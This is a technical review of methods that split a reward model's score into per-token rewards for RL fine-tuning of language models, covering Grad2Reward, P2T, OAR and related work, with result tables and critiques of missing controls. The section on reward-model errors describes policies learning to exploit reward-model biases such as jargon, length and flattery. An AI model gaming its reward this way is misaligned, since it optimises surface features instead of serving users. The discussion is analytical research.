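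The argument requires a discount factor of γ = 1, which Koo and colleagues use. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the hundredth token is worth 0.37 at the first token, but the same reward spread evenly over all 100 tokens is worth 0.63. The scale of the total also matters because of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Multiplying the scores by 1.8 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the penalty's coefficient β by 1.8, although Koo and colleagues write that any linear transformation preserves the optimal policy. Their weights avoid this problem because they add up to 1.

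Training may still move away from that optimum, as in the earlier example of a policy that learns to repeat itself. In the table, A leads to the higher score, but the rewards from the second token onward are 0.54 for A and 0.75 for B, so PPO pushes the policy towards B. Raw Shapley values also favour B, whereas prefix differences favour A.

Koo and colleagues' mixture reduces the problem. With a weight of 0.8 on the shares and 0.2 on the sparse reward, the second token's reward is 0.83 for A and 0.90 for B. A gets the larger reward once the sparse reward has a weight of about 0.3. Putting some reward on the final token therefore protects against this kind of error, but it makes the rewards sparser.

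Splitting the reward across tokens can also make training look better than it is. Koo and colleagues found that dense rewards drastically reduced the value network's loss, which they interpret as better prediction of long-term returns. But splitting the reward also shrinks the returns the network has to predict, since less reward remains near the end. With equal shares for every token and Koo and colleagues' weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the squared error would fall to about 41% of its sparse-reward level if the score were equally hard to predict at every position. A lower loss therefore doesn't show that the attributions are informative.

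Hu and colleagues multiply advantages by token weights, which avoids summing rewards over later tokens. Because these weights are all positive, a flaw in a good response still becomes more likely, and a small weight can only slow this down. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), which concerns models that reason about images, similarly amplifies the advantages of tokens that depend on the image through a "mass-conserving" mechanism, but it doesn't attribute a reward model's score.

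## What the training experiments show

In most published comparisons, a policy that learns from gradient-based token rewards gets higher test scores than one that learns from a single reward per response. The reason is harder to establish because switching to token rewards also changes how the optimiser sums rewards, and in some experiments it gives the policy a second reward model that the single-reward policy lacks.

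### Rubric rewards from a judge

Zhang and colleagues used Grad2Reward to train three policies, ranging from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Llama 3.1 8B. They used four datasets of open-ended questions, each with its own rubric: HealthBench and RaR-Medicine for medical advice, ResearchQA for scholarly questions from 75 fields, and RaR-Science. A frozen copy of the initial policy judged the training responses. Two larger models graded the test responses, to 500 questions per dataset, using a different prompt, so the gains are less likely to come from exploiting one judge's weaknesses.

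The two comparison methods pay a single reward per response. One is plain GRPO. The other, RuscaRL, also uses the rubric to guide the policy's exploration. These are the scores for the 1.5B policy with Qwen3-30B as the test grader, including the two gradient norms that Zhang and colleagues tried in place of gradient × embedding:

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
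|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 | 41.7 |
| RuscaRL | 40.7 | 34.3 | 53.9 | 44.1 | 43.3 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 | 41.3 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 44.6 |

Across three policies, four datasets and two graders, Grad2Reward beat GRPO in all 24 comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. It beat RuscaRL in 20 of the 24, by 1.3 points on average. The 24 comparisons come from only 12 pairs of training runs, since both graders scored the same trained policies. Luck could explain any single result, but if Grad2Reward made no difference, the chance of it beating GRPO in all 12 pairs would be about 1 in 4,000.

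Length might explain some of the improvement in scores. A longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria, and the scores aren't adjusted for length. Zhang and colleagues print one pair of answers, to a question about malaria tablets, and the Grad2Reward answer is much longer. They call it accurate, but it first states that chloroquine doesn't work against *P. falciparum*, one of the two malaria parasites it discusses, and later that the drug works against most strains of malaria.

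On HealthBench and RaR-Medicine, GRPO needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as many training steps as Grad2Reward to reach the same performance. The difference in training time must be smaller, because each Grad2Reward step also runs a backward pass through the judge for every criterion that the response meets.

Three further experiments with Grad2Reward vary the set-up:

- **A different optimiser.** With RLOO, the 1.5B policy's average lead over the sparse reward was 2.7 points, close to the 2.9 points with GRPO. But the lead on ResearchQA rose from 1.9 to 5.0 points, and on RaR-Medicine it fell from 2.8 to 0.4. The optimiser may have caused these shifts, though they could also be ordinary variation between runs.
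- **A stronger judge.** Replacing the 1.5B judge with Qwen3-30B raised the average only from 44.6 to 45.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a policy can judge itself well enough. It could also mean that training makes little use of better attributions. If the larger judge is more confident, its softmax shares would also be more uniform.
- **New test questions.** After training on RaR-Medicine, Grad2Reward scored 42.1 on HealthBench, against 37.6 for GRPO. After training on RaR-Science, it scored 26.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, against 24.7% for GRPO. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of better factual accuracy, but the gap is about three questions, and guessing among the four options would score 25%.

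### A mislabelled baseline

Zhang and colleagues' table of attribution methods has a row labelled "Vanilla-GRPO" with scores of 32.2, 27.7, 41.2 and 36.2. Their main results list those as the scores of the 1.5B model before any training, and list 39.5, 32.7, 53.1 and 41.6 for the trained GRPO policy. No corrected table seems to have appeared.

The mistake affects the paper's conclusion that dense gradient-based rewards beat sparse ones. Both gradient norms look like large improvements over the mislabelled row, and Zhang and colleagues cite these improvements as strong evidence for that conclusion. The L1 norm is actually 0.4 points worse on average than the trained policy, and the L2 norm is 0.1 points better. Each norm is better than the trained policy on two datasets and worse on two.

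The corrected comparison is better evidence for gradient × embedding. All three variants use the same judge, softmax and optimiser, and differ only in how they turn a gradient into an importance score. If the improvement came from dense rewards in general, or from the way Grad2Reward sums future rewards, the variants that use norms should have improved too.

A difference in scale complicates this, because a softmax depends on how far apart its inputs are. Qwen2.5-1.5B's embeddings have 1,536 coordinates. If a gradient's coordinates look like random draws from a normal distribution, its L1 norm is about 31 times its L2 norm. If the embedding's coordinates are around 0.02 in size and unrelated to the gradient, gradient × embedding is typically about 0.02 times the gradient's L2 norm. The L1 inputs would then be roughly 1,500 times as large as the gradient × embedding inputs.

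With the same softmax temperature for all three, the L1 variant could give most of the reward to a few tokens while Grad2Reward spreads it almost evenly. Grad2Reward's advantage over the norms might then come from not concentrating the reward rather than from identifying the right tokens. A training run that splits the reward equally among tokens would test this. An equal split is a strong baseline, since Chan and colleagues found that it accounted for most of the gain from attention credit in dialogue.

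### Reward models in mathematics

Zhang and colleagues also ran one experiment that applied Grad2Reward to a reward model's score instead of a judge's verdict. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, using a reward model that scores whole solutions. They compared Grad2Reward with three methods that use process reward models: PQM, PURE and a standard one whose model is trained on step labels.

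| Method | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME25 | AIME24 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard process reward model | 71.6 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 57.5 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 52.5 |
| PURE | 76.0 | 30.8 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 26.6 | 70.0 |
| Grad2Reward | 77.6 | 36.7 | 38.3 | 16.6 | 26.6 | 65.0 |

Grad2Reward scores highest or ties for highest on five of the six benchmarks, but some of the gaps are small. Its lead on AIME25 is one problem out of 30, and PURE's lead on AMC23 is two out of 40.

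The table has no run that uses the same reward model but gives its score only at the last token. Grad2Reward gives the full score at that token in addition to the token shares, so such a run would differ only in leaving out the attributions. Without that run, the results show that this reward model provides a good training signal, but not that splitting its score helped.

Wu and colleagues do include a comparison of this kind for P2T, their method for splitting the step scores of a process reward model. Their main results compare GRPO, which rewards only a correct final answer, with GRPO plus P2T. The figures are average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks:

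| Policy | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with P2T | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3% | 48.0% | 53.8% | +5.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.8% | 26.4% | 35.8% | +9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8% | 50.4% | 57.2% | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 63.3% | 66.7% | 69.2% | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking mode | 40.0% | 47.8% | 53.0% | +5.2 |

P2T scored higher on every benchmark in every row, and on all five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as input. The gains are large, but part of the difference must come from the extra information provided by a process reward model, which the P2T runs use and plain GRPO does not.

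Wu and colleagues measured the effects of step scores and attribution separately on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO alone reached 48.0%. Giving every token the score of its step raised this by 2.6 points to 50.6%, and using attribution to redistribute that score within each step raised it by another 3.2 points to 53.8%. Of the results from Grad2Reward and P2T, this is the most direct evidence that attribution of a reward model's score improves training. However, it comes from one policy, and under the stated rule for assigning token rewards, the average token's bonus in a long step is only a fraction of a percent.

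The other rows have no run with step scores alone. Nobody can say how much of Llama's 9.4 points came from attribution.

The choice of process reward model mattered more than the attributions. P2T reached 53.8% with ReasonFlux-PRM, 52.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and 50.0% with a Skywork model. The Skywork result is lower than the 50.6% from ReasonFlux-PRM's step scores without attribution. For the model that reads images, switching process reward models cut P2T's gain over GRPO from 2.6 points to 0.4. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend first checking that the process reward model is reliable on the training data. They tested step scores alone only with ReasonFlux-PRM, so it is unclear whether the attributions still help when the step scores are poor.

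#### Other token rewards

Wu and colleagues also compared P2T with two methods that get token rewards without attribution. PRIME trains a reward model alongside the policy, using only correct and incorrect final answers, and takes token rewards from the difference between its log-probabilities and a reference model's. SPRO does something similar with the policy itself, so it needs no separate reward model. All the runs started from Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a model fine-tuned on mathematics and code:

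| Training | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| GRPO | 33.5% |
| PRIME | 36.0% |
| SPRO | 38.4% |
| GRPO with P2T | 40.7% |

P2T scored highest on all six benchmarks, but it is the only one of the four methods that learns from a ready-made process reward model. Its lead over SPRO is 2.3 points, and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, step scores alone added 2.6 points. The process reward model could therefore account for the whole lead. A run on Eurus with step scores alone would test this.

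The same problem affects two other claims. Wu and colleagues took DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already finished training with outcome rewards, and continued training it with P2T on the same data. Its accuracy rose by 6.8 points on AIME24 and 12.1 points on MinervaMath. They credit the finer token rewards because the data was unchanged, but the process reward model was new and may have contributed. They also report that P2T matched GRPO's best accuracy on AIME25 in a quarter to a third as many steps when training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the token rewards from that of the process reward model either.

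The conference version of P2T reports the same benchmark scores, so it doesn't count as a second set of runs.

### Removing tokens compared with taking the gradient

Neither Grad2Reward nor P2T includes a run with exact occlusion. The closest substitute comes from Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), who trained policies with both gradient and occlusion attribution in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their method, OAR, has no reward model and attributes the policy's own final answer, because the reward in their experiments comes from a program that checks the answer and has no gradient.

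The OAR-P version replaces one token at a time with padding and measures how much the policy's probabilities for the final answer change, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how two distributions differ. The OAR-G version adds a little random noise to all the embeddings at once, measures the same divergence, and takes the size of gradient × embedding. Without the noise, the two distributions would be identical, so the divergence would be at its minimum and its gradient would be zero.

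Both versions ignore whether a token made the answer better or worse. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 within a response and convert each score s into a weight:

- s / τ if s is below the threshold τ
- 1 + β·(s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s is at or above it

The defaults are τ = 0.4 and β = 2. The method then rescales the weights to average 1 and multiplies the GRPO advantage by them. For example, four tokens with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 get weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 3, which become 0, 0.44, 0.89 and 2.67 after rescaling.

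Li and colleagues compared this with plain GRPO, with random weights between 0 and 1, and with a bonus for tokens where the policy was uncertain (high entropy). The table gives their averages. For the two 7B models, the average includes some scores that count a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts is right.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
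| Random weights | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

OAR-G kept roughly 75% to 85% of OAR-P's gain over GRPO. If the same held for a reward model, the one-pass gradient would be a reasonable replacement for occlusion, and most further gains would have to come from changing something other than the attribution method. The control with random weights shows that uneven weights have no effect by themselves.

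However, OAR-P and OAR-G differ in how they scale a token's effect as well as in exactness. Suppose the answer has two options and each token adds a separate amount c to the log-odds of one of them. For small effects, the divergence from removing a token is proportional to c², while the gradient score is proportional to |c| (ignoring the difference between padding and a zero vector). A token with half the effect of the strongest one would score about 0.25 under OAR-P and 0.5 under OAR-G. With the default threshold, its weight before rescaling would be 0.63 under OAR-P and 1.33 under OAR-G. Both versions rank the tokens in the same order but boost different sets of them. The small gap between OAR-P and OAR-G therefore doesn't measure the error of the gradient estimate.

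Li and colleagues also checked the attributions without training. In 500 responses, they replaced a token with the policy's second choice, let the policy finish the solution, and recorded whether a correct answer became wrong. OAR-P was the most reliable at ranking highest the tokens whose replacement made the answer wrong, followed by OAR-G, and both did better than entropy.

#### Cost and the choice of threshold

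OAR-G took 1.4 times as long per token as plain GRPO during the policy updates. OAR-P took 4.2 times as long with all the altered responses in one batch, and 18.7 times as long with them processed one by one. These ratios are lower than expected from the number of forward passes. An ordinary update takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so 300 extra passes for a 300-token response should take about 100 times as much arithmetic as an ordinary update. The program may reuse computation or alter fewer tokens, and other parts of an update also take time. For occlusion on a reward model, measuring the added time is safer than assuming these ratios.

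Changing the threshold had a much larger effect than changing the attribution method. These results are for OAR-G with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Threshold | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 90.5 | 75.8 |
| τ = 0 (boost only) | 81.5 | 61.3 |
| τ = 0.3 | 91.2 | 78.1 |
| τ = 0.4 (default) | 91.4 | 78.7 |
| τ = 0.7 | 89.8 | 74.2 |
| τ = 1 (suppress only) | 85.2 | 70.1 |

Three of the five thresholds did worse than plain GRPO. On MATH500, scores vary by 17.4 points across the thresholds, whereas OAR-P and OAR-G differ by 0.3 points. If Li and colleagues chose the default threshold using these same benchmarks, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

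Li and colleagues marked the τ = 0 run as unstable or collapsed, which is strange. With β = 2, its weights run from 1 to 3 before rescaling, while the default's run from 0 to 3. It therefore treats tokens more equally than the default does and should behave more like plain GRPO. Either boosting without suppression has some harmful effect that the weights don't make obvious, or individual runs sometimes fail for other reasons.

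Another test compared two targets for OAR-P's attribution. Attributing the probability distribution over answer tokens gave 78.4 on MATH500. Attributing only the likelihood of the answer that the policy wrote gave 77.3, which was still 1.5 points above plain GRPO. The likelihood is the closer analogue to a reward model's score because both are single numbers.

Two newer methods also avoid reward models. *GRAIL* uses gradients and activations to weight GRPO's advantages by how sensitive the final answer is to each token, and reports an average accuracy gain of 3.60% over GRPO on five models. *CoRT* gets token credit from one extra forward pass and reports a gain of 4.4 points over a matched version of GRPO on instruction-following tests. Both support the general idea that tokens should get unequal credit. Neither replicates Grad2Reward or P2T, and no independent replications of those two seem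 to exist yet.

### Missing controls

The table lists five controls that would help explain the gains.

| Control | Grad2Reward | P2T | OAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for every token | No | Yes, within each step | Yes (plain GRPO) |
| Random or shuffled credit | No | No | Random weights |
| Exact removal of tokens | No | No | Yes, for the policy's own answer |
| Integrated gradients | No | Unclear | No |
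| Range across repeated runs | No | No | No |

**Shuffled credit** would probably be the most informative test to add. The trainer computes the token shares, then assigns them to tokens at random within the response, or within the step for P2T. This keeps the total reward, the optimiser and the unevenness of the shares, and removes only the link between a token and its attribution. It would also settle the question of scale in the Grad2Reward comparison. The run would take no more computation than the original. OAR's random weights are a weaker test because they don't have the same distribution as OAR's own weights.

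A small experiment that trains with exact occlusion would show how much performance is lost by using the linear estimate. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, 500-token responses and Grad2Reward's 256 responses per update, occlusion takes about 8 minutes of GPU time per update under the earlier assumptions. A run of 500 updates would take about 67 GPU-hours. A judge would need several times as many GPU-hours because it scores each criterion separately.

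Integrated gradients with 20 steps would take only about 5 GPU-hours in the same experiment. P2T may already include a run with integrated gradients, but its two versions label that result differently. Running all three methods on the same reward model, with the same rule for assigning token rewards, would isolate the effect of the attribution method. Koo and colleagues' comparison of SHAP, LIME and attention did not include gradients.

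Repeated runs matter most for the smaller differences. If the final scores of identical runs had a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a true difference of 1 point with 80% probability would take about 16 runs of each method, while a difference of 3 points would take three or four. A handful of runs could therefore confirm or refute the 3.2 points that Wu and colleagues attribute to redistribution, but testing the gap of 0.3 to 0.5 points between OAR-P and OAR-G would take far more runs than anyone is likely to fund.

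## Whether an influential token is a responsible one

More accurate attributions improve training only if the policy should learn from a token's influence on the score. An advantage compares a token with the other tokens the policy might have written at that point, and allows the rest of the response to change with the choice. Occlusion and the gradient methods instead compare the token with a null token and keep the rest of the response fixed.

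Let V_t be the average final reward if the policy continues from the first t tokens of a response. *OPPO* (2026), a paper on token credit in reasoning, gives the ideal advantage of a token as the change in this average when the policy writes it:

A_t = V_t − V_{t−1}

These advantages add up to R − V_0, where R is the response's reward and V_0 is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Integrated gradients and Shapley values instead add up to R minus the score of a null response. Suppose the policy averages 3 on a prompt, one response scores 2, and a null response scores −1. The advantages in that response add up to −1 and the attributions to 3, because the response is worse than the policy's usual answer but better than the null response. Subtracting the group's average, as GRPO does, corrects the total but not how the attributions divide it among the tokens.

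### An early mistake with little influence

Suppose a problem asks how many committees of three a club of ten people can form. The order of the members doesn't matter, so the answer is 120. The policy names "combinations" as its method 60% of the time, and it gets the right answer in 90% of those attempts. Otherwise it names "permutations", and it corrects the mistake and reaches 120 only 5% of the time.

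Before the policy names a method, its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. Writing "permutations" lowers the chance to 0.05, so the advantage of that word is −0.51. If the response goes on to calculate 10 × 9 × 8 = 720, the advantages of all its later tokens add up to only −0.05, because the response was already almost certain to fail.

Now suppose a reward model gives the finished response −2.0, and a researcher changes one token at a time:

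| Change | New score | Credit for the original token |
|---|---|---|
| "permutations" becomes a null token | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| "permutations" becomes "combinations" | −2.3 | +0.3 |
| The final "720" becomes a null token | −0.8 | −1.2 |

These scores are invented, but a reward model could easily produce this pattern. Blanking the method word leaves the wrong calculation and the wrong answer in place, so the score hardly changes. Substituting the correct word makes the response contradict itself, which lowers the score, so the word that caused the failure gets positive credit. Computing Shapley values would also blank other tokens, but it would never replace the calculation with the one the policy would have written after "combinations".

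This problem affects a process reward model less, because the model can mark the choice of method as wrong before the calculation appears. Wu and colleagues claim that P2T penalizes the "culprit" tokens in a wrong step most heavily. This claim is more plausible when the mistake and its consequences fall in different steps.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much the answer to this question depends on whether the rest of the text can change. They used 20 solutions by a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, to ten hard mathematics problems. In one test, they interrupted the solution before and after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Sentences with calculations changed the answers most. In another, they had the model rewrite the rest of the solution 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. They kept only the comparisons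 in which the sentence the model wrote instead had a different meaning. In this test, planning and backtracking sentences mattered more than calculations. They suggest that earlier sentences may already have determined the calculations.

Bogdan and colleagues also ran a test closer to occlusion, in which they kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured the effect on each later sentence. The average correlation between these effects and the resampling results was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and the two tests measure partly different effects. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions, so influence on a fixed text carries some information about what happens when the text can change. But it is a weak guide, and it seems weakest for sentences far apart, where the consequences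 of an early choice of method would appear.

### Why an imperfect signal can still help

Unlike attribution, estimating the advantage directly requires sampling many continuations of the response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes VinePPO, which samples several continuations from a point in the response and averages their rewards. Sampling eight continuations at every token of a 500-token response would generate about a million extra tokens, because the average continuation is 250 tokens long. The estimates would also be noisy. If half the continuations succeed, the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of 0.25, and reducing that to 0.05 takes 200 continuations per token.

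A signal can also be useful without equaling the advantage. In the committee problem, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so subtracting the average of 0.56 makes a success worth 0.44 and a failure −0.56. If every token receives the response's value, "combinations" gets 0.9 × 0.44 − 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.34 on average and "permutations" gets −0.51, which are their exact advantages.

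If an attribution method multiplies the value at the method word by 0.2 because the word has little influence on the finished text, the averages become 0.07 and −0.10. The policy still learns the right method, but at a fifth of the speed. The weight would have to be more than seven times as large in failed responses as in successful ones to reverse the direction for "combinations". Positive weights on a shared advantage are therefore fairly safe, though they can slow learning about the most important decision in the response. Rewards that keep the attribution's sign lack this protection, as the credit of +0.3 in the table shows. P2T adds its token rewards to the full GRPO advantage, so the method word keeps at least its ordinary update in a wrong step.

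### Opposite uses of sensitivity

Like OAR, several methods from 2026 measure a token's sensitivity by changes in the policy's own probabilities instead of attributing a reward model's score. Some give sensitive tokens more credit, and others give them less.

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, give it more. Their program picks out up to ten spans in a mathematical solution, such as calculations and sentences, and replaces one span at a time with padding. It then measures how far the log-probability of the solution's own final answer falls. Larger falls lead to larger weights, between 0.5 and 4, on the advantage in DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with three runs per setting:

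| Model | Weights from masking | Equal weights | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3% | 83.4% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 76.4% |

The gain over equal weights is about one point, and at the end of training it was statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-3B. Inverted weights did worse than equal weights on all three models, which is better evidence that the ranking of spans matters. Random weights from the same range also make the updates larger on average, so larger updates alone don't explain the gain. Training took 32% to 74% longer, and the method did not consistently improve results on MBPP+, a set of programming exercises.

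Calculation chains were 11 times as common among the most important spans as among the least important. Set-up text such as "let x denote" was only 0.37 times as common. Such text often contains the choice of method, so we would expect this pattern from the committee example, although the set-up may also matter little in easy problems. Importance was almost as high in correct solutions as in incorrect ones. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that a span can be critical for producing a wrong answer, and their method takes the sign from the advantage.

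The sizes of the reported effects don't fit the formula. Masking one step header reportedly raised the answer's log-probability by 633. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so the policy would have had to give its own answer a probability below e^−633 before the masking, and it would never have sampled such an answer. These numbers therefore can't be changes in plain log-probability, though the ranking of the spans could still be right.

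In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) give sensitive tokens less credit. Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR), keeps the response fixed and adds a statement to the prompt that the solution to come is either correct and brilliant or wrong and terrible. It measures each token's sensitivity by how much its log-probability changes.

Among the tokens that moved noticeably under both the praising and the condemning statement, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction. They should have moved in opposite directions if the shifts indicated which tokens helped. Large shifts fell mostly on words such as "So", "But", "Wait" and "Therefore", which the policy could easily replace with others, while digits and operators hardly moved. CSCR therefore reduces a token's weight by up to 20% if the token moves by more than 0.05, then rescales the weights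 to average 1.

Averaged over five competition benchmarks, CSCR scored 53.7% with Qwen3-1.7B and 73.3% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 49.0% and 71.2% for GRPO. These gains are surprisingly large for a mild change to about one token in six. GRPO improved the smaller model by only 1.3 points. CSCR also made the responses longer, which may have helped.

He and colleagues also tried raising the weights of sensitive tokens by up to 20%. This beat GRPO too, though by less than lowering them did, which weakens the case that the gain comes from sensitive tokens deserving less credit. Their main experiments include no run with random weights, which would test whether any small differences in weight help. Larger reductions, of up to 50% or 100%, made training collapse. They explain that the sensitive tokens, although less informative, keep a long solution coherent.

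*CoRT* also changes the prompt, scoring the same response once with a rubric's criteria and once without them. It treats the difference in a token's log-probability as a sign that the token depends on the rubric, and turns these differences into bounded weights on the GRPO advantage. It gained 4.4 points over GRPO and was competitive with methods that train a separate network to find the relevant tokens.

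*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) extends the replay by repeating it for each of several rewards. If a database query has the right format but selects the wrong column, the formatting tags get most of the credit for format, and the column name gets most of the penalty for the wrong result. *CoCA* (2026) repeats the replay for each criterion in a rubric and keeps the criterion's total credit unchanged.

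CoRT and CSCR may use similar measurements in opposite ways because a criterion, unlike general praise, can refer to particular words. This isn't a full explanation, because He and colleagues found the same pattern when they put correct and incorrect reference solutions in the prompt.

The conflict between CSCR and the masking method is easier to resolve. Khandoga and colleagues measure how a span affects the answer, whereas CSCR measures how the prompt affects a token. A digit in a calculation can be vital to the answer and still be almost certain given the text before it, so no change to the prompt changes its probability much. Neither method measures the token's advantage, which is close to zero when the policy was almost certain to write the token, because writing it then barely changes the expected reward.

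Extra weight on such a token also has little effect. The update to the sampled token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. At p = 0.99, raising the weight from 1 to 4 raises the product of the weight and 1 − p from 0.01 to 0.04, while a token with p = 0.5 has a product of 0.5 at a weight of 1. This may be one reason the gains from masking are small.

### Errors in the reward model

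An accurate attribution can still reward the wrong words if the reward model scores them wrongly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models on pairs of responses that differed in one surface feature and compared the models' preferences with people's. Miscalibration, a measure of how far the two differ, exceeded 50% for vague answers and for jargon, but was only about 15% for structured formatting, which people also tend to like. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found a correlation of 0.34 between one reward model's scores and response length.

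Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score for each piece of jargon. Exact occlusion gives each piece a credit of 0.5, which correctly describes its effect on the score. A sparse reward also encourages jargon, but noise from the rest of the response slows the learning. Token rewards reduce that noise, so the policy may learn to use jargon faster, just as it would learn a good behavior faster.

If a reward model prefers longer responses and counts null tokens towards length, it gives the null response the same length bonus as the real one. The bonus then cancels out of the attributions from occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values. It returns to the token rewards when the trainer divides the whole score among the tokens, or adds the null response's score to make the rewards sum to R(E).

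Removing such preferences from the reward model is difficult. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models rely on several correlated surface features, such as length, flattery and expressed confidence, and argues that correcting one shifts the policy's optimisation towards others. It also cites 2025 work in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

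Rubrics have a related problem. In one rubric-based experiment cited there, criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses were more likely to meet them. Token rewards from a judge, as in Grad2Reward, could therefore encourage length even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

Wu and colleagues recommend giving the token rewards a smaller weight, or increasing the weight gradually during training, when a process reward model is less reliable. This limits the damage from random errors but only delays the damage from a consistent preference for jargon, because that error has the same direction in every update.

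Developers can look for these errors before training. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response in a pair to neutralise its formatting, verbosity or tone while keeping its content, then measures how much the reward model's preference changes. Attributions for the same responses might help find the words responsible, but there are mathematical limits on what anyone can infer from them.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

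Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that complete and linear attribution methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at answering some questions about a model's behaviour. The result holds for any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks.

Suppose a model has one input, x, and outputs 0 at the reference input x = 0 and 1 at the real input x = 1. Completeness requires the attribution to be 1, whatever the model outputs in between. The output might rise steadily from 0 to 1, or it might rise to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then fall to 1. Lowering x slightly from 1 reduces the output in the first case and raises it in the second, but the attribution is the same in both, so it can't show which will happen. The same argument applies to an additive score with many inputs, because linearity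 allows each part to be treated separately.

Token rewards have a similar gap. They should reflect how the chosen token compares with other words the policy might have written, but occlusion compares it with a null token. If the null token scores 0 and the chosen token scores 1, the chosen token gets a credit of 1, whether another word would have scored 3 or −2.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a rich class contains models for which these methods fail, but they may work much better on a particular trained reward model. It also concerns conclusions about a model drawn from an attribution, so it doesn't show that attributions make bad rewards on average. The theorem doesn't cover occlusion or gradient × embedding, because they aren't complete. Occlusion still fails on the one-input example, because with a single input it gives the same number as a complete method. The plain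 gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change to the input, but not necessarily the effect of replacing a word.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) derives a related limit for strongly correlated features. Models that rely on different features can fit the same data equally well, so no single ranking of feature importance can be faithful to all of them. This is another reason two equally accurate reward models could credit different tokens, with one model rewarding jargon and the other a confident tone.

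Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then evaluating the model on inputs that answer it. For token rewards, the nearest equivalent is to score the response with replacement words sampled from the policy. Three replacements at each of 20 positions take 60 forward passes per response, or about 36 minutes of GPU time per update under the earlier assumptions. This wouldn't find the mistake in the committee problem, because the text after the replaced word stays fixed.

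Estimating a token's advantage requires new continuations, but a sample of tokens would be enough to test an attribution method. A test could use 100 responses of 500 tokens, with five positions chosen in each, and sample eight continuations from before and eight from after each chosen token. That would generate about two million tokens, roughly twice as many as one training update with 2,048 responses. Each estimated advantage would be noisy, but 500 of them would show whether the attributions correlate with the advantages at all.
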